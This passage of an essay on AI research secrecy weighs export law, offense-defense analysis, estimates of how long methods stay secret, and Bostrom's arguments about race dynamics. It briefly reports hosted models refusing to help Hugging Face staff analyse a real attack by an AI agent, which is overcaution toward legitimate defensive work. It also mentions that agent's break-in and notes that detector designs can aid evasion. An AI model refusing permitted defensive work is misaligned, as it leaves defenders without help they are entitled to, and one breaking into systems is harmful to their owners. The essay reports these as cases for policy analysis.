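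Under the export rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), government-funded researchers kept the exclusion if they followed the security controls they had agreed to, but lost it for exports that violated those controls. Under guidance in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), however, a scientist who published without the clearance her grant required would not violate the export rules, though she might face penalties under other laws.

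Private employers have the most freedom to limit publication because the First Amendment binds only the government. Google can forbid its researchers to publish a method for reasons a court would reject if an official gave them. This makes it tempting for officials to ask companies to restrict research on the government's behalf.

The Supreme Court has limited officials' use of informal pressure to suppress speech. In 1963 it ruled that a Rhode Island commission's informal warnings to book distributors amounted to a system of prior restraint, and in 2024 it held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech. But someone has to sue and show that what officials call a request was a threat. A company that depends on government approval for its next model may prefer to withhold a paper, and the researcher who wrote it may never learn that the request came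 from the government.

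## Whether withholding AI research reduces harm

A company may lawfully forbid its researchers to publish, and officials may be tempted to ask it to. Whether anyone is safer as a result is a separate question. The case for withholding a piece of research rests on four claims:

1. The research would help people who want to do harm.
2. Those people would not soon get it some other way.
3. Defenders lose less from the secrecy than attackers do.
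4. Somebody puts the delay to good use.

Delaying publication can prevent some harm even if nobody uses the time to prepare, because attackers can't use a tool they don't have yet. But if the concern is a single catastrophe, a delay without preparation only postpones it.

### Who gains from a paper

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out the factors that determine whether publication helps attackers or defenders more. How much it helps an attacker depends mainly on whether she would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or getting it from another attacker, and whether she can use it. Her ability to use it depends on whether she reads and understands the research, how much the paper leaves for her to work out or buy, and whether she can use defensive knowledge to attack. For example, the design of a detector may show her how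 to evade it.

They ask the same two questions about defenders and add three more:

- How many additional people will work on a solution once they know of the problem?
- Does an effective solution exist?
- How hard is it to get the solution to everyone who needs it?

A publication most helps people who can apply the knowledge but could not discover it themselves, a group Shevlane and Dafoe describe as being in a "Goldilocks zone". The zone differs for each part of a release. A new insight mostly helps groups just behind the leaders, while code helps less skilled groups.

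Publishing the university team's method for halving the cost of training would help a fairly narrow group. A criminal group with a few graphics cards can't use it, and the best rival laboratories may find it themselves within months. It would most help a well-funded laboratory slightly behind the leaders, or a state programme with plenty of chips and few top researchers. So the paper would probably help some harmful actors, but not most of the people who might misuse a finished model.

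AI agents could change which groups are hindered by withholding a paper. Agents that turn papers into code let weaker groups use them, while agents that do original research let more groups make the discovery without the paper. The first effect still seems limited when authors don't release their code.

Shevlane and Dafoe advise authors to judge a whole line of research instead of one paper. Critics of OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 said that its text was too hard to control to be useful for propaganda, but that soon began to change with later models. The advice is sound for forecasting, but using it as a publication rule would extend a restriction from one paper to every paper that might lead to similar results.

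### How soon others would have it

Researchers often defend publication by saying that another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think authors should ignore this and ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" That is the right question for someone writing a rule for everyone. Their argument is less convincing for a single company, which would bear the disadvantages of secrecy while a competitor such as DeepSeek published the method anyway.

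A simple calculation gives a sense of how long a secret might last. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, assumes that each route to a substitute for a withheld model has a constant chance of succeeding in any given month, and that the routes are independent. The same assumption works for a withheld method. If the average wait is 10 months for rediscovery and 6 months for a leak, the monthly rates are 1/10 and 1/6. The rates add, and the expected delay is one divided by their sum:

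1 ÷ (1/10 + 1/6) = 3.75 months

The expected delay is shorter than either wait because the secret ends with whichever event happens first. If the embargo expires after L months, the expected delay to a rival falls from m to m × (1 − e^(−L/m)), where m is the expected delay without an expiry date. The inputs in this table are illustrative, not estimates.

| Average wait for rediscovery | Average wait for a leak | Expected delay with no end date | Expected delay under a six-month embargo |
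|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 6 months | 3.75 months | 3.0 months |
| 4 months | 6 months | 2.4 months | 2.2 months |
| 24 months | 6 months | 4.8 months | 3.4 months |
| 10 months | 24 months | 7.1 months | 4.0 months |
| 10 months | No leak | 10 months | 4.5 months |

How long a method stays private depends mostly on the fastest route by which it can spread. If leaks continue at the same rate, raising the average time to rediscovery from 10 months to 24 keeps the method private for only about one more month. Stopping leaks altogether adds more than six months. A developer that blocks papers but loses staff to competitors may therefore gain little from its publication rules.

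In the first row, the chance that the rival has the method within six months is about 80%. Extending an embargo from six months to twelve would add only about 0.6 months to the expected delay.

The assumptions are generous in some respects. Several teams often approach the same idea at once because chips have become cheaper or an earlier paper has suggested it, so the chance of rediscovery probably rises with time. The routes also affect each other. For example, a rumour that a company has halved its costs is a partial leak that makes rediscovery more likely.

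### What the open-model lag measures

No one has measured how long unpublished AI methods stay secret. The nearest available figure is how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the average lag since January at four months. For each day, it found the most recent date when no closed model was significantly better than that day's best open model. Requiring the open model to score strictly higher would raise the estimate to six months. Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

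The true lag may be longer. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, and that closed developers don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 8–10 months on private tests and 4–6 months on public ones. Its authors warn that some private-test results may understate open models' performance, because testers often run these models through outside companies that may serve degraded versions.

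Estimates of the lag in hacking ability are similar. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found a lag of four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten in 2025, according to Commey. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the best open model on its index of cyber abilities.

These figures are close to the 3.75 months in the calculation only because of the inputs it happened to use. The lag measures how far open models trail closed ones, not how long methods take to spread. An open developer may learn a method within weeks and then wait a year for enough chips to use it. It may also catch up without learning the method, through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why the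 Chinese model Kimi K3 is far behind on developing software exploits. A closed developer may also use a method internally for months before it releases a model built with it. The lag therefore shows roughly how soon others get comparable tools, which is useful for planning defences, but it can't show whether withholding papers contributed to the delay.

### Why AI is unlike a software flaw

Many defenders of open AI research borrow an argument from computer security, where researchers usually publish a flaw once a fix is ready because longer secrecy leaves users unaware of the flaw while criminals find it themselves. A University of Washington team made a similar argument in 2019 for releasing Grover, a model it had built to generate fake news so that others could learn to detect it. One of the Brown students who copied GPT-2 also drew a comparison with security researchers, noting that they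 often wait only about a month before publishing.

Shevlane and Dafoe accept that publication often helps in computer security, because programmers can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Software also has a constant supply of flaws that outsiders can find, so an attacker may well discover one without help.

Other fields lack these advantages. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key and its lock system. The only complete remedy was to replace the lock system by hand in every affected building. Research on uranium centrifuges is worse still, because a centrifuge design helps a country build nuclear weapons without helping other countries protect themselves.

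They think AI misuse often resembles these harder cases because it exploits ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used a synthetic voice to impersonate a company's chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is too useful to give up. Detection is only a partial solution. When Grover's developers filtered its articles through their own detector, the articles that got through were harder to detect unless the developers also trained the detector on many of them. A telephone company would also have to monitor calls to catch fake voices, and would sometimes flag real ones.

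"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) tentatively concludes that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing does in computer security. The paper doesn't measure that fraction. It also leaves out the general benefits of open science and structural risks such as military instability, so its conclusion is only part of a case for or against secrecy.

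The examples are somewhat dated. The comparison with computer security fits better in one respect than it did in 2020, because much of the present concern is about AI that finds and exploits software flaws, which companies can patch. But a training method is not a flaw in a product, so the university team has no company to warn and no patch to wait for. Withholding the paper can only give defenders time for general preparation.

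The effect of withholding a paper also depends on who the defenders are. Shevlane and Dafoe had in mind large platforms such as Facebook, which employ many AI researchers and could probably discover a relevant insight themselves. These platforms lose little if a paper stays secret. A hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software has no such research staff.

### A model of who is delayed

Commey's model is about the small defenders. It compares four ways for a laboratory to handle a model that it has already built:

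- keep the weights and control access;
- give selected defenders access first, then release the weights;
- release the weights at once with safeguards;
- release them at once with almost none.

When an AI model is withheld, sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, look for substitutes. Defenders do too, but may be slower. Opportunistic attackers mostly wait for something free and easy to use. The framework subtracts the harms of access from its benefits, giving later effects less weight. Its other inputs include how useful the AI model is to each side, how many defenders it reaches, how well safeguards deter casual misuse, how much they hinder honest users, and the disadvantage of being unable to recall the weights.

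In Commey's analysis, restriction gives sophisticated adversaries an access advantage over defenders if and only if the adversaries find substitutes faster. If a group finds substitutes at a yearly rate λ, the chance that it still lacks one after t years is e^(−λt). Compared with restriction, immediate release therefore adds an expected q × e^(−λt) to the group's abilities at time t, where q is the model's usefulness to that group. In the baseline case, adversaries take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute and defenders about 1.43. After one year of restriction, 39% of adversaries and 50% of defenders would still lack one, so release would add more to the defenders' abilities if the model were equally useful to both groups.

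Release is not necessarily the better policy, because opportunistic attackers have hardly any substitutes for the model and would gain almost everything it offers. Commey compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of inputs. Release with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and release with minimal safeguards in 6.8%. These percentages depend on which combinations were chosen, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access was best in only 7.7% of combinations when the range of inputs was narrower, and in 32.3% when it was wider.

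Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long each side takes to find a substitute and how long defenders take to turn access into working protection. Until someone measures them, the model can only show which facts would settle an argument about release.

Much of this changes for a paper, which has no safeguards, so the policy that won most often isn't available. Opportunistic attackers without chips gain little from a training method, which weakens the case for control. In Commey's model, controlled access won 38.2% of the time when opportunistic misuse was in the top quarter of its range and only 2.5% when it was in the bottom quarter. But small defenders can't train a large model either, so they would also gain little until somebody else used the paper to build something for them. The paper would therefore mainly help well-equipped adversaries and the few large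 developers that might defend against them. Commey's model also covers a laboratory's decision about a single AI model, whereas a training method improves many later ones.

The question of whose access a restriction delays still applies. An official who wants to withhold the university team's method should be able to name the groups that would lack it, estimate how soon each would get it anyway, and say what each would have done with it.

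### Near-term benefits and long-term risks

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) argues that whether withholding research reduces harm may change over time. In the short run, sharing code and findings lets more people use existing methods at almost no cost. He thinks this is mostly good, although the effect is small because so much was already public. Over the medium term, openness might speed up research by spreading ideas, or slow it by making research less profitable. He leans towards thinking that research would speed up if a single developer published more.

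In the long run, he worries more about competition than speed. If every developer has the same algorithms, more of them will be close to the lead when someone is about to build a superintelligent system. Suppose making such a system safe takes six more months of work after it is otherwise finished. A developer with a year's lead can do that work, but one with a month's lead may have to choose between skipping it and letting a less careful competitor finish first. A developer with a small lead faces the same choice about a safety measure that makes the system much slower.

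This is a better argument for withholding than the fear of misuse, because it doesn't depend on a malicious reader. However, in the illustrative calculation, a withheld method gives its owner a lead of less than four months, and Bostrom's example requires six. Chips, data and skilled staff might supply the rest, but then secrecy would explain only part of the lead.

Bostrom suggests that a developer might publish openly at first and stop later, since anything published long before the critical period would have spread by then. But a developer that keeps the right to stop can't credibly promise to share the eventual benefits. Several companies have since become more secretive, roughly as he described, though their reasons seem at least partly commercial. They also had no agreed way to tell when the critical period began.

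### What secrecy costs

Withholding research weakens outside checks before anything else. Bostrom thinks developers can fool themselves more easily about a system's safety than about its capabilities, because they get more objective feedback on capabilities. If he is right, outsiders improve safety work more than they improve capability work. He concludes that sharing safety methods is good as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. That exception could be large, because one finding often serves both safety and capability work.

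Defenders can also lose a method they need, as civilian cipher designers did while IBM kept differential cryptanalysis secret. A case from July 2026 shows how a restriction can block legitimate users, although it applied to models rather than research. After an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, the company's staff asked commercial models to help analyse the attack, but the models refused because the requests contained real attack code. The staff finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open model running on their own computers, and went through more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Commey. The refusals don't show that hosted models are less useful to defenders overall, but a company without a model it could run itself would have found the analysis harder.

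Secrecy also makes teams repeat each other's work, including failures such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's private programme. Someone who wants AI to progress more slowly might count the wasted effort as a benefit, but safety teams waste effort too, and they usually have fewer people to spare.

The most serious long-term objection to withholding research is that it concentrates power. Krakovna wrote in *Clopen AI* (2016) that many people were "justifiably afraid" of concentrating the power to create general AI and determine its values. A secret method makes its owner's chips more productive. If methods become three times as efficient each year, the trend Barnett cites, a developer 3.75 months ahead gets as much from 10,000 chips as its rivals get from about 14,000. The lead from each secret is temporary, but a developer that keeps finding and withholding new methods can stay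 ahead indefinitely.

Publishing algorithms spreads the advantage of knowing them but leaves other advantages in place. Bostrom points out that if everyone knows the same algorithms, then access to chips and data determines who leads, and power over AI follows existing wealth more closely. Some people would prefer that to control by whichever company made a lucky discovery. But he also describes how openness could help a small group take the lead if chips are plentiful and only one insight is missing, because the group could add that insight to everything others have published.

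The objection that secrecy concentrates power seems strongest when the secrecy has no end date and no outsider can read the research, because nobody else can then tell how large the holders' advantage has become. A short embargo would concentrate much less power. Letting an auditor read the withheld papers would not give others the same advantage, but it would at least reveal it.

### What past delays bought

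Supporters of withholding reply that even a few months matter when progress is fast. Epoch measured an average gap of 8 points on its capability index between open and closed models in early 2026, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. AISI describes the lag in cyber abilities as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before similar abilities become available without safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic of open release who doubts that defenders can keep up, because hospitals can't change their tactics in a week as ransomware gangs can.

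Earlier delays had mixed results. Commey counts 264 days between GPT-2's announcement and its full release. In that time OpenAI gathered some evidence about misuse, but it had no detector that it would rely on alone. Delaying the bird flu papers for months produced no way to share them with health laboratories. DeepMind's embargo gives Google time to build products, but DeepMind has not said whether it gives anyone time to do anything else. Anthropic used its delay of the first Claude for safety research, but it was withholding a model rather than research, and it decided for itself how to use the time.

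The researchers who found the flaw in DNA screening software made the best use of a publication delay because they knew what needed fixing and which companies had to fix it. A delay is less useful for a general training method, which presents no specific flaw to fix and no known group of companies to fix it.

Commey's formula for early access shows that a short publication delay is much less useful when defenders are slow. The formula gives the probability that a defender has protection working before the planned release and before an adversary gets a substitute. Suppose the release comes after six months and an adversary takes 3.75 months on average. A defender who needs an average of three months succeeds about 54% of the time, but one who needs an average of a year succeeds only about 21% of the time. A longer delay would help the slower defender only slightly, because the adversary will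 usually have a substitute within six months.

Governments have begun trying to help defenders act faster. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that checks software flaws found with AI and passes them to the people who can fix them. Commey notes that the announcement gave no figures on how quickly those people fix the flaws. He would tie any early access for defenders to milestones, such as tested patches and protected systems, instead of a date. Applying this approach to a withheld training method would first require defining the milestones.
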